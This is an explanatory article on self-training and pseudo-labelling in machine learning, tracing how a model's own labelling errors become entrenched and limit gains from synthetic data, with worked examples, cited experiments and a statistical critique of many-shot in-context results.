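# How errors accumulate when a model trains on its own labels, and why this limits the gains from more synthetic data

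## What are self-training and pseudo-labelling?

Self-training means training a machine-learning model partly on labels it produced itself. The model first learns from a few examples that a person has labelled correctly. It then labels a much larger set of unlabelled examples and trains on those labels as if they were correct. These labels are called pseudo-labels, and many authors also call the whole procedure "pseudo-labelling".

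Self-training and pseudo-labelling are appealing mostly because correct labels are harder to get than unlabelled data. Correct labels usually come from people, and *Semi-Supervised Learning of Classifiers from a Statistical Perspective* (2021) lists money, time and ethical difficulties among the obstacles to getting them. Unlabelled data is often already available. The gap can be wider for language models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) points out that a useful label for a maths problem may have to include the whole worked solution, while maths problems without solutions exist in large quantities.

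Ground-truth labels are labels known to be correct from a source other than the model. Self-training starts from a small set of ground-truth examples, called the seed set.

### The loop

A bank's help desk is a convenient example because a real dataset exists for it. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) released BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer messages that people had sorted into 77 intents, or things a customer might want. Some intents are very similar. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs under "card lost", but "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs under "link to existing card". The paper's best classifier sorted 85.2% of new messages correctly when trained on ten labelled messages per intent (770 in all), and 93.4% when trained on the full training set.

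Now suppose the bank has only 16 labelled messages, as in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2025). At least 61 of the 77 intents then have no examples. The loop goes as follows.

1. **Train on the seed set.** The model learns from the 16 messages and their true intents. Gu and colleagues also gave it the names of all the possible intents, without which it could hardly guess the other 61.
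2. **Label unlabelled inputs.** The model reads messages from the unlabelled pool (up to 5,000 in these experiments) and writes an intent for each. "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" should come out as "failed top-up". A customer whose top-up went through and then vanished should get "reverted top-up", and it is easy to imagine a model writing "failed top-up" there too.
3. **Keep some or all of the labels.** Most versions discard the labels in which the model has little confidence. Some keep everything.
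4. **Learn from them.** A model learns from the 16 true examples and the surviving pseudo-labels together.
5. **Repeat.** The improved model labels the pool again, or labels the next batch, and the process continues until the pool runs out or someone stops it.

The teacher is the model that writes the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. They may be two separate models or one model at two different times. A round is one pass through steps 2 to 4.

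In a classifier that learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, step 4 has a simple mathematical form. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that the student minimises roughly like this (leaving out a penalty on large weights):

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|U|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in U}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)$$

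Here *S* is the seed set of *m* examples, *U* is the set of pseudo-labelled examples, *h* is the student, and ℓ measures how far the student's answer is from the label. The formula applies the same ℓ to the true label *y* and the pseudo-label *ỹ*. It doesn't distinguish correct pseudo-labels from wrong ones, so it trains the student to match both in the same way. The only control is γ, which sets the weight of the pseudo-labels as a group.

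### How a student can beat its teacher

It is not obvious that self-training should work. The labels in step 4 contain only what the teacher could already produce, so a student that copies them perfectly will perform the same as the teacher. Amini and colleagues note that if the model labels the whole pool at once and trains on all of it, the new classifier performs the same as the old one. They give this as the reason for labelling only part of the pool in each round.

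The new information comes from the inputs. In an invented example, the bank receives only two kinds of message, A and B, equally often, and a program turns each message into a single number. The A messages scatter around 0 and the B messages around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The teacher model has one labelled A, at 1, and one labelled B, at 4, so it draws its dividing line halfway between them, at 2.5. The best line is at 2, and the teacher's line misclassifies about 3.7% of messages.

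Now the teacher labels a very large pool. The student averages everything labelled A (0.11) and everything labelled B (4.13) and draws a new line halfway between the two averages, at 2.12. The error drops to 2.4%. A second round moves the line to 2.03 and the error to about 2.3%, which is practically the lowest any line can reach. The line improved even though every round contained wrong pseudo-labels, because the pool had two clumps with a gap between them, and two labelled messages were too few to locate that gap.

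Self-training assumes that examples which cluster together mostly share a label, and it needs a reasonably accurate initial teacher. For linear classifiers on clustered data, a theoretical result in the Amini survey shows that if the teacher's error is below a certain constant, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to *d*/ε² is enough to bring the student within ε of the best possible error, where *d* is the number of input variables. Training a good enough teacher takes a number of labelled examples proportional only to *d*. Self-training does not always get this close to the best possible error. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) analyses a similar setting and finds that repeated rounds improve accuracy even when they eventually stop short of the optimum.

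It also helps to make the student's job harder than the teacher's. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) had the teacher label clean images, then added noise to the student's training by distorting the images and randomly switching off parts of its network. The distortions made the student learn that a shifted or recoloured dog is still a dog, which the labels alone would not have taught it. With 1.3 million unlabelled images, the teacher scored 83.3% and the student trained with noise scored 83.9%, but a student trained without noise scored only 83.2%. With 130 million images, the student trained without noise did slightly better than its teacher, at 84.3% against 84.0%, and the one trained with noise reached 85.1%.

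### A short history

*Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) dates the first uses of self-training to 1965–1970. According to Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Optimistic Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification*, statisticians introduced it as a less computationally demanding substitute for trying every possible labelling of the unlabelled data and keeping the one that fits best. In 1975 McLachlan studied a problem much like the A-and-B case above and found that repeated relabelling was asymptotically optimal if the unlabelled pool grows without limit and the labelled sample is moderately large. His simulations with finite pools suggested that a single round of relabelling gave a better rule than the labelled data alone.

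Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied a simple form of the method to deep neural networks, using the class the network currently rates most probable as the true label. On handwritten digits with 600 labelled examples, the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at the start of training and then increased it gradually, because too much weight too early disrupts learning even from true labels. Xie and colleagues later scaled the method up to 300 million unlabelled images, with a student at least as large as its teacher. Over three rounds, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test of the time, reached 87.6%, then 88.1%, then a record 88.4%.

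### Three forms in language models

In the most direct form, a language model labels a body of text, and then it or a successor trains on the result. *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training* (2021) did this with questions in a language for which the model had no labelled examples. The model answered the questions, and its most confident answer to each became a training label if the confidence was high enough. Sometimes there is no separate teacher, as in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022), a speech recognition paper that took labels from a very recent version of the model being trained, so each round of labelling and training was very short.

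Another form leaves the weights alone and puts the self-labelled examples in the prompt. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A pseudo-labelled example in a prompt is called a pseudo-demonstration. Gu and colleagues placed up to 2,000 of these next to the 16 true examples. They also tried the method with no seed set, so the labels depended only on what the model had learned in its original training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sorted 61.5% of the bank messages correctly with no examples, and 78.0% with its own more confident labels in the prompt. That is 33 more correct messages in a test of 200, though the true gain may be somewhat smaller because 78.0% is the score at the best prompt size they tried. The effect is still large for a procedure that uses no outside answers.

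In the prompt form, running several rounds means putting the pseudo-demonstrations from one batch into the prompt that labels the next. The demonstrations can also contain reasoning. In a study by He and colleagues, a model wrote several solutions to each unlabelled maths problem, and the researchers kept the problems on which the final answers agreed. Between 91% and 100% of the answers they kept were right, depending on the dataset. Yet accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points on one set of problems and 1 on another, and it fell slightly on a third. They suspect that the examples, though mostly correct, were often irrelevant to the question.

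Self-labelling is hardest to see in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the safer version, the score comes from a verifier that checks the answer independently of the model, such as a program that runs the model's code. In the self-labelling version, the score comes from the model itself. The model may grade its own answers, or the training procedure may reward every attempt that matches the most common answer. The most common answer then serves as a pseudo-label, even though no file of labelled examples ever exists.

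### Two neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Learning from a stronger model is usually called distillation. As in self-training, one model labels data and another learns from the labels. But a stronger teacher's labels contain information the student lacks, and its mistakes need not be the ones the student would have made. In self-labelling, the mistakes are the model's own. Xie and colleagues also distinguish the two methods by purpose. Distillation often aims to produce a smaller, faster model, whereas they wanted a student better than its teacher, so they gave it at least as much capacity.

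The other distinction is between labelling existing inputs and generating whole texts. In the bank example, real customers wrote the messages and the model supplied only the intents. A model can also write the messages, which makes both the input and the label synthetic. The A-and-B case worked because the clumps in the pool existed independently of the model, but here the model creates them. If it never writes a complaint about a reverted top-up, labelling its messages will not add one to the data.

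### Three ways of adding synthetic data

When people speak of "more synthetic data" they may mean more examples in one round, more rounds, or harder problems. These can fail separately.

Pseudo-labelling more examples in one round doesn't change the teacher, so the share of correct labels stays about the same. If 80% are right, 10,000 pseudo-labels include 2,000 wrong ones. The seed set also becomes a smaller share of the training data. The bank's 16 true messages are a fifth of the examples when there are 64 pseudo-labelled ones, and under 2% when there are 1,000. Krijthe and Loog kept the labelled data fixed on a collection of standard datasets and added up to 256 unlabelled examples. Self-training generally beat training on the labelled data alone, but with hard pseudo-labels, which assign each example a single class with no allowance for doubt, performance sometimes got worse as the unlabelled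 data grew.

Over several rounds, each new teacher inherits the previous teacher's errors. A model that trains on its own wrong predictions can also grow more confident in them, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls confirmation bias. Errors also build up in the invented A-and-B example if nine messages in ten are of kind A. Suppose the line starts at 2, where this method would put it if every label were true. It then misclassifies 2.3% of messages. After one round the line has moved to 1.86 and the error is 3.0%; after two it is at 1.78 and the error is 3.5%. The student places the line midway between the two groups' averages, which does not suit groups of such unequal size, and each round of labelling moves the line further from the right place.

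On harder problems, many of the model's labels are wrong from the start. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right on 91% of the sentences in a test of financial sentiment but on only 36% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If it labelled questions like those in bulk, nearly two in three pseudo-labels would be wrong before any filtering. Adding examples it had labelled itself to the prompt gained it two more correct answers out of 99. Newer models can label much harder problems correctly, but every model has problems it can't label reliably, and it has the most to learn from those. A common precaution is to start with the examples on which the model is most confident and add less confident ones in steps, on the theory that the model will have improved by the time it reaches the difficult ones. This works only if learning from the easy problems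 makes the model better at labelling the hard ones.

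## How does a model's mistake become its own training data?

The right intent for the bank customer whose top-up went through and then vanished is "reverted top-up". Suppose the model gives "failed top-up" a probability of 0.6, "reverted top-up" 0.3, and all other intents combined 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the steps that follow are those of ordinary training.

### One wrong label, step by step

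The model picks the most probable class, so the message gets the pseudo-label "failed top-up". The student then trains on it with the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, write out the version that most self-training methods use. For a single input it amounts to

$$L=-\,\mathbf 1(q>t)\,\log p_{\hat y}$$

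Here *ŷ* is the pseudo-label, *q* is the probability the teacher gave it, *t* is the confidence threshold, and *p* with the subscript *ŷ* is the student's current probability for that class. The first factor is 1 if the label passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the true intent.

With a threshold of 0.5 the label passes, and the loss starts at −log 0.6 = 0.51. The student can lower it only by raising the probability of "failed top-up". It does so through the raw scores that the network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. A training step with step size η changes the score of class *c* by

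$$\Delta z_c=\eta\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[c=\hat y]-p_c\bigr)$$

The score for "failed top-up" therefore goes up by 0.4η, the score for "reverted top-up" goes down by 0.3η, and the rest go down by 0.1η. One large step with η = 1.5, used here in place of many small ones, changes the three probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. The loss falls from 0.51 to 0.23, so training appears to be going well, but the loss against the true intent rises from 1.20 to 1.97.

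More steps on the same label raise the probability of the wrong class to 0.86, then 0.90, and past 0.95 on the eighth step. FixMatch, a widely used method from 2020, sets its threshold at 0.95, so the label would now pass a much stricter check than the one that first let it in. Each step also changes the model less as the probability approaches 1. Once the student has fitted the label, this example contributes almost nothing to further training, and nothing in its loss term would move the answer back. This is confirmation bias in a single example, and Arazo and colleagues say the resulting model tends to resist new changes.

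The error spreads because the network uses the same weights for every message. Suppose another customer writes that a top-up "disappeared overnight", and the model correctly favours "reverted" with a score of 0.48, against 0.42 for "failed". If the training step on the first message shifts this message's scores by half as much, "failed" rises to 0.54 and "reverted" falls to 0.37. The model now has both messages wrong. At the next labelling, the second message also passes the threshold of 0.5, so the model trains on its wrong label, which shifts the scores of similar messages.

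A strict confidence threshold from the start excludes a mistake that begins at 0.6 but not one that begins at 0.97. According to *CoVar* (2026), neural networks' confidence scores often cluster near the extremes and track accuracy only weakly, so some errors receive the same confidence as correct answers. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), which concerns medical scans, describes how early errors then become entrenched. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) measured the accuracy of pseudo-labels that passed a threshold of 0.95 on photographs of the sky. It was 94.6% when 1% of the images had true labels and 97.7% when 40% did. In the first case, more than one in twenty accepted labels was wrong, and the model trained on those labels as if they were correct.

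Soft labels weaken this push. A soft label is the teacher's whole list of probabilities, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, instead of the single class "failed top-up". If the student's probabilities already match that list, the scores don't change, and the model stays as uncertain as it was. In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) compared soft and hard labels on three image datasets. Soft labels gave 86.9% accuracy against 85.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 62.2% against 59.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. But a network trained only on the true labels scored 63.9% on CIFAR-100, so self-training lowered accuracy there with both kinds of label, though less with soft ones. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference between soft and hard labels in their smaller experiments.

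### Why a pattern in the errors matters more than their number

People mislabel data too, and networks can learn well despite many such errors. Suppose 1,000 similar messages about vanished top-ups should all be labelled "reverted top-up", but 900 have wrong labels, scattered at random over the other 76 intents. The correct intent still has 100 labels, while each wrong one has about 12. A student that fits these labels as well as possible will give "reverted top-up" the highest probability and answer correctly every time. If instead only 600 labels are wrong, but all 600 are "failed top-up", the student will learn to answer "failed top-up", even though the labels are four times as accurate.

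Errors like those 600 are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern in the inputs, so a student can learn them. Random errors largely cancel during training because they push the weights in many directions, but systematic errors all push the same way.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) varied the wrong labels on handwritten digits from evenly spread to heavily skewed towards one false class. Networks held up as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves robustness to evenly spread noise, under a technical condition on the network, and leaves noise that depends on the class or the input to future work. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), the wrong labels on CIFAR images always pointed to the next class in the list. The network tolerated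 a few of these errors, but its accuracy collapsed at higher error rates, unlike with random noise.

A teacher's mistakes are nearly always systematic. Its labels come from a fixed calculation on the input, so if it gets one vanished top-up wrong, it will probably get most of them wrong in the same way, and the number of "failed top-up" labels in that group will be closer to 1,000 than to 600. The student is usually a network of the same type, so it can represent the mistake. Self-training still helped in the A-and-B example because the wrong labels were a small minority of each clump and had little effect on the student's averages. When the teacher mislabels a whole clump, it has no correct majority to outweigh the errors, and more messages of the same sort only repeat them. This is one source of the error floor, the error that remains however many pseudo-labels one adds.

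### The 2019 experiments on confirmation bias

In 2019, when other methods of using unlabelled images seemed better than pseudo-labelling, Arazo and colleagues set out to show that confirmation bias was holding it back. They gave a 13-layer network the true labels of 500 or 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated the rest of the training images as unlabelled. After ten passes over the labelled images, the network labelled the others, then updated those labels after every epoch (a pass over the data). The labels were soft, but because vague labels can leave a network stuck, the training objective also included a term that favoured concentrating each prediction on one class. Such a term restores some of the push towards confident predictions that soft labels remove.

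With 4,000 true labels, this naive version got 11.4% of held-out images wrong, compared with 19.3% for a network trained on the true labels alone. With 500, the error rates were 52.4% and 43.6%. The comparison is rough because the networks trained on true labels alone used extra image distortions and a different test set, but it suggests that pseudo-labeling helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500. The naive version fitted its pseudo-labels closely, and its certainty about the images it got wrong rose steeply during training.

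One of their repairs was mixup, which blends two training images in a random proportion and blends their labels to match, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 truck. If the cat photo has the wrong pseudo-label "dog", the network rarely trains on that photo with the full label "dog", so it becomes certain of the mistake less easily. They also put at least 16 true labels in every batch, the small group of examples used in one training step, by reusing the labelled images more often. Otherwise, with 500 true labels and batches of 100, a batch would contain about one true label on average, which gives very little correct guidance early on, when the pseudo-labels are at their worst.

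| Error on held-out images | CIFAR-10, 500 true labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 true labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

Setting a minimum number of labelled images per batch helped most where true labels were scarce. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, adding the minimum to mixup gained only a quarter of a percentage point. This is consistent with a later result from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who fixed the labelled share of each batch at 20% or 40% and gained less than 0.2 points on any dataset, using seed sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Raising the minimum to 64 per batch pushed the error with 500 labels back up to 19.4%, perhaps because the same few labelled images then filled most of every batch.

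The repairs did not work for every network. WR-28, a different design with 1.5 million weights, still had a 29.5% error with 500 labels, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut the error to 14.1% at a rate of 0.1 but did not help at 0.3 (30.6%). Adding random colour changes to the lighter dropout lowered the error to 10.9%. With all these changes, the 13-layer network reached a test error of 8.8% with 500 labels. With 250 labels its error was 9.4%, while WR-28 and a third network both stayed above 23%. Mixup is still in use. *ADAPT* (2025), a method for keeping malware detectors up to date, uses it to reduce overconfidence, and mentions "self-poisoning" as another name for the problem of a model learning from its own mistakes.

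### What happens as the seed set shrinks

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested how the size of the seed set affects label accuracy. They ran FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, on two moons, a toy dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents. The final label accuracy was almost the same with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per crescent, but much lower with 2. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy dropped just as abruptly, from 94.9% with 40 true labels, close to the 95.4% of training on all the labels, to 59.1% with 10.

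The sharp drop makes sense if the training loop either corrects its early errors or locks them in. Wen and colleagues found that the model corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 of 200 training iterations. They then supplied better labels, obtained by grouping nearby points, for five epochs at different points in training. This helped most at the very start.

Their remedy for real images is to first train a network on all the images without labels, use its internal features to group similar images, and spread the true labels within each group. The method uses these borrowed labels to guide early training, then drops them. It also uses the groups to choose which images a person should label. On CIFAR-10 with ten labeled images, accuracy was 58% when the images were chosen at random, 77% when they were well chosen, and 83% when they were well chosen and the borrowed labels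 guided early training. Accuracy with random choices had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs, so some of the apparent weakness of self-training is bad luck in which images were labeled. With 40 labeled images the method brought no gain, and using the borrowed labels for too long hurt performance.

The number of classes matters as well as the number of labels. Wang and colleagues ran FixMatch on photographs of birds, increasing the number of species from 10 to 200 while keeping 15% of the images labelled. Pseudo-label accuracy fell, and test accuracy fell rapidly with it. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which draws a boundary between each class and the others that false labels can shift. Their replacement loss compares each image with a group of images that share its pseudo-label. The correctly labelled members resemble the image more than the mislabelled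 ones do, so they have the most influence on the update. Starting from the same pre-trained model and with equally accurate pseudo-labels, this loss did much better than cross-entropy. It depends on the features placing birds of the same species near each other.

### Correcting the teacher with the student's results

Mixup, dropout and extra true labels all make the student less likely to fit wrong labels. Pham and colleagues changed the teacher instead, and their toy example shows why that might help. They took 2,000 points in two crescents, with true labels for only 6. In a typical run, a network trained on those 6 classified them correctly but drew a poor boundary elsewhere. A student trained on that network's pseudo-labels got half of all the points wrong, including a few of the 6. Its errors on the 6 were evidence that the pseudo-labels were bad, but ordinary self-training keeps the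 teacher fixed, so it can't use those errors to correct the teacher.

In Meta Pseudo Labels the teacher and student train in alternation. The student takes one step on the teacher's pseudo-labels. The procedure then measures the student's loss on true labels and adjusts the teacher's weights to make that loss smaller:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\;L_{\text{true}}\bigl(\theta_S-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_S}L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)\bigr)$$

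θ_T and θ_S are the weights of the teacher and student, and the expression in the large brackets is the student after its one step. The teacher becomes less likely to produce pseudo-labels that made the student worse on known answers and more likely to produce those that made it better. The student doesn't train on the true labels until a short final stage. On the crescents, this method found the right boundary far more often than plain pseudo-labelling.

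The method also worked at scale. With true labels for a tenth of ImageNet, it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the method that Pham and colleagues also used to help train the teacher. With all of ImageNet's labels and the 130 million unlabelled images that Xie and colleagues had used, it reached 90.2%, compared with their 88.4% on the same type of network. Training required keeping two very large networks in memory at once, and the biggest run took 11 days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

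The correction can only fix mistakes that show up on the seed set. In the bank example, 16 messages cover at most 16 of 77 intents, and if none of them concerns a top-up, a teacher that confuses the two top-up intents may go uncorrected. Learned correction may also add little to a newer method. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), adding it alone to a method that already adapts its confidence threshold did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. It helped when combined with a better choice of examples.

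### Training too long between labellings

How long the student trains before it becomes the teacher matters a great deal. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) used a system that reads text aloud and takes labels for which words to stress or which emotion to express. To label a recording, they froze the system and searched for the label that best explained the sound. They trained seed models for 100 epochs with true labels for 0.5% to 20% of the data, then alternated labelling with 3, 10 or 50 epochs of training.

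Training for 50 epochs was too long. With 1% of the stress data labelled, the F1 score of the pseudo-labels fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the labels mark most of the stressed words and few others.) On the emotion task, label quality in the 50-epoch loop dropped well below the seed model's for every seed size. Ten epochs gave the steadiest results, though 3 sometimes did better late in the loop.

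The likely explanation is that networks learn simple, widely shared patterns before they memorise individual oddities. A student that stops training early has learned the patterns most labels share, so it can still correct isolated errors when it relabels the data. After 50 epochs, a student has had time to memorise individual wrong labels, and it repeats them in its predictions.

Long training is less dangerous when the model doesn't relabel the data afterwards. Sanders and colleagues chose the round whose pseudo-labels were most accurate on held-out true labels, froze those labels, and trained a new model on them from scratch for 1,000 epochs. With 5% of the emotion data labelled, the new model's speech scored an F1 of 49.6 out of 100 on an automatic emotion recogniser, against 39.4 for a model whose labels came from a single pass. Listeners preferred the new model to the single-pass model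 about 63% of the time. They also preferred a model trained on all the true labels to the new model about 63% of the time.

The loop helped only within a range of seed sizes. On the emotion task, 50 labelled recordings were too few for any improvement, and with 20% of the data labelled, the loop gave no gain on either task. The method also needs true labels outside the seed set to decide which round to keep.

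### Fresh weights and a second network

One way to keep a model from carrying its mistakes forward in its weights is to retrain it from scratch. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022), on finding landmark points in images, does this before every round. It also splits the unlabelled images into two fixed halves. The model trains on one half and labels the other, then the halves swap, so the model never labels images whose wrong labels it has just fitted. Neither measure removes a systematic error, because a newly initialized model can learn the same error from the labels on the other half.

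The evidence for restarting each round from fresh weights is mixed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from earlier weights, and continuing scored higher on all three datasets, by less than a point on two and by 65.9% to 62.2% on CIFAR-100. Their continuing students started from whichever earlier weights had scored best on held-out true labels, which already screens out rounds that went wrong. Restarting may do better where no such check exists, or where each round is long enough for the student to memorise its labels, but their comparison doesn't show whether it does.

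Another way to interrupt the loop is to have two networks label images for each other. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and each learned from its own pseudo-labels and from the other's most confident ones. Each also trained on labels naming a class the image almost certainly did not belong to, and gave uncertain labels less weight. On CIFAR-10 with 40 true labels, accuracy was 91.8%, against 88.3% for FixMatch. FixMatch with only the last two additions reached 90.2%, so the exchange accounts for 1.6 points of the gain, about the size of the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the exchange added 2.5 points.

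The networks' pseudo-labels also grew more alike during training, even though their parameters stayed far apart. Doubling the weight on the partner's labels raised the error, which Yao and colleagues attribute to wrong labels from the partner. Two networks with the same architecture that learn from the same 40 images may well share systematic errors, and then each network's labels would reinforce the other's errors.

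## Does performance fall as self-labelled examples are added, and is a long prompt to blame?

If a teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, adding more of its labels should help less and less, and may eventually do harm. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding more and more pseudo-demonstrations to a prompt. Performance rose, peaked and, on most tasks, then fell. Prompt length could also explain the drop, because a prompt with 1,000 examples is very long and language models sometimes handle long inputs badly. To separate the two explanations, Gu and colleagues ran a control with correctly labelled examples.

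### The prompt experiments

The experiments tested GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o on 16 datasets. Five were classification tasks: the bank messages, two versions of CLINC (user queries sorted into 150 intents or ten broad domains), FewEvent (100 types of event) and financial news sentences sorted by sentiment. Six were translation tasks from English into languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Faroese. The other five tested reasoning, with graduate-level science questions, competition maths and three kinds of puzzle.

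The procedure was the same as for the bank messages, with 16 truly labelled examples for classification and translation and a filter that kept the model's most confident labels. The test set usually had 200 inputs from outside the pool.

The main result is an average gain of 9.94% over the true examples alone for GPT-4o-mini, and 6.05% for GPT-4o. These are probably relative gains, because the paper calculates its other gains that way. For instance, labelling the 200 CLINC queries in several batches, with earlier labels in the prompt, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5%. The paper reports this increase of five percentage points as 6.8%.

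The peak size is the number of self-labelled examples at which performance is highest. For classification they tried up to 2,000 examples, and for translation up to 200. These were the best sizes:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FewEvent | 2,000 | 500 |
| CLINC, intents | 2,000 | 500 |
| CLINC, domains | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Financial sentiment | 500 | 100 |
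| Bemba | 100 | 100 |
| Fijian | 150 | 150 |
| Faroese | 150 | 100 |
| Venetian | 100 | 200 |
| Tuvan | 64 | 100 |
| Sardinian | 64 | 100 |

The list has no reasoning tasks, and their pools of examples were too small to show much of a curve anyway. The science task, for example, had only 99 questions for the model to label.

In four of the 22 cases, the best size was the largest one tried (2,000 for GPT-4o-mini on three classification tasks and 200 for GPT-4o on Venetian). In those cases, performance may peak at a larger size or not at all. In the other 18, it peaked before the largest size tried.

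GPT-4o's performance peaked with fewer self-labelled examples than GPT-4o-mini's on four of the five classification tasks. This counts slightly against the idea that errors cause the fall, because GPT-4o is the better model and should have put fewer wrong labels into its prompts. But GPT-4o may have had less to learn from the examples, so that its gains ran out sooner.

The reported peaks are not very reliable. Another description of the curves in the same work puts GPT-4o's best number of examples on the bank messages at 100, not 1,000, and GPT-4o-mini's on financial sentiment at 100, not 500. The abstract of one version put the best performance at over 1,000 examples, but the abstract of the version published in July 2026 (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations*) drops that number and refers only to "consistent scaling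 behaviors".

### The ground-truth control

As a control, Gu and colleagues filled the prompts with only ground-truth examples and increased their number in the same way. In the results they show for six datasets, both models kept improving beyond the prompt size at which performance with self-labelled examples had peaked.

A correct intent label is about as long as a wrong one, so 1,000 correctly labelled bank messages make a prompt about as long as 1,000 pseudo-labelled ones. If length alone caused the fall in performance, both curves should have turned down at about the same number of examples. They did not, and Gu and colleagues conclude that accumulating errors in the pseudo-demonstrations caused the decline.

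The control is good evidence that length alone did not cause the fall on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that accumulated errors caused it, because the two kinds of prompt differ in more than their wrong labels. The confidence filter favours inputs that are easy for the model, while the ground-truth examples include hard ones, and the model may learn little from examples it would have got right anyway. Length could also matter in combination with errors, if 5 wrong examples among 50 do little harm but 100 among 1,000 do much more.

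Gu and colleagues did not measure the label accuracy of the pseudo-demonstrations at each prompt size, or the effect of putting wrong labels into the ground-truth prompts at the model's own error rate. Both measurements would have tested the error explanation directly.

*MILES* (2026) comes close to a third test, which is to remove the wrong pseudo-labels and see whether performance improves. Its system stores reusable reasoning instructions and learns which of them to apply, using problems on which most of the model's answers agree. In one experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, the system performed about as well when it learned only from the confident answers that were correct as when it learned from all the confident answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a few confident errors need not matter, but the test used AIME 2025, which has only 30 competition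 problems, so it could have detected only a large difference. The system also stores individual reasoning steps, many of which can be right even when the final answer is wrong, whereas a bank message labelled with the wrong intent has no such correct parts.

### How much of the fall could be chance?

Gu and colleagues ran each scaling curve only once. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75%. On a random sample of 200 messages, its score has a standard error of

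$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{200}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. A measured 75% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 69% to 81%.

Testing two prompt sizes on the same 200 messages removes some of this noise, because both are tested on the same hard messages. The remaining noise comes from messages that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 of these and neither prompt is really better, so each is a coin flip. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 messages. A fall would have to reach about nine messages, or 4.5 points, before chance became unlikely to explain it. On financial sentiment, where both models got about 98% right, that score meant only four or five errors in the whole test, so one or two sentences could easily decide which prompt size did best.

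Noise in the scores can also make a curve seem to peak and then fall. For translation, Gu and colleagues tried 32, 64, 100, 150 and 200 examples. If performance were the same at all five sizes, the highest score would occur at 200 only one time in five, so about four curves in five would seem to peak earlier and then fall. Eleven of the twelve translation curves did, not far above the nine or ten expected by chance.

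Some of the drops in translation score are probably still real. This score measures how closely the output matches a reference translation, character by character. Gu and colleagues ran the baseline comparisons three times, and the score typically varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 100. The classification scores also varied by less than a point between runs, but those runs used the same 200 messages, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a different 200.

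The choice of examples also adds noise. *From Few to Many* found that the gains from very long prompts often come from a few highly influential examples. If so, the score at each size depends partly on whether the prompt happened to include them, and a single run cannot separate this effect from that of size.

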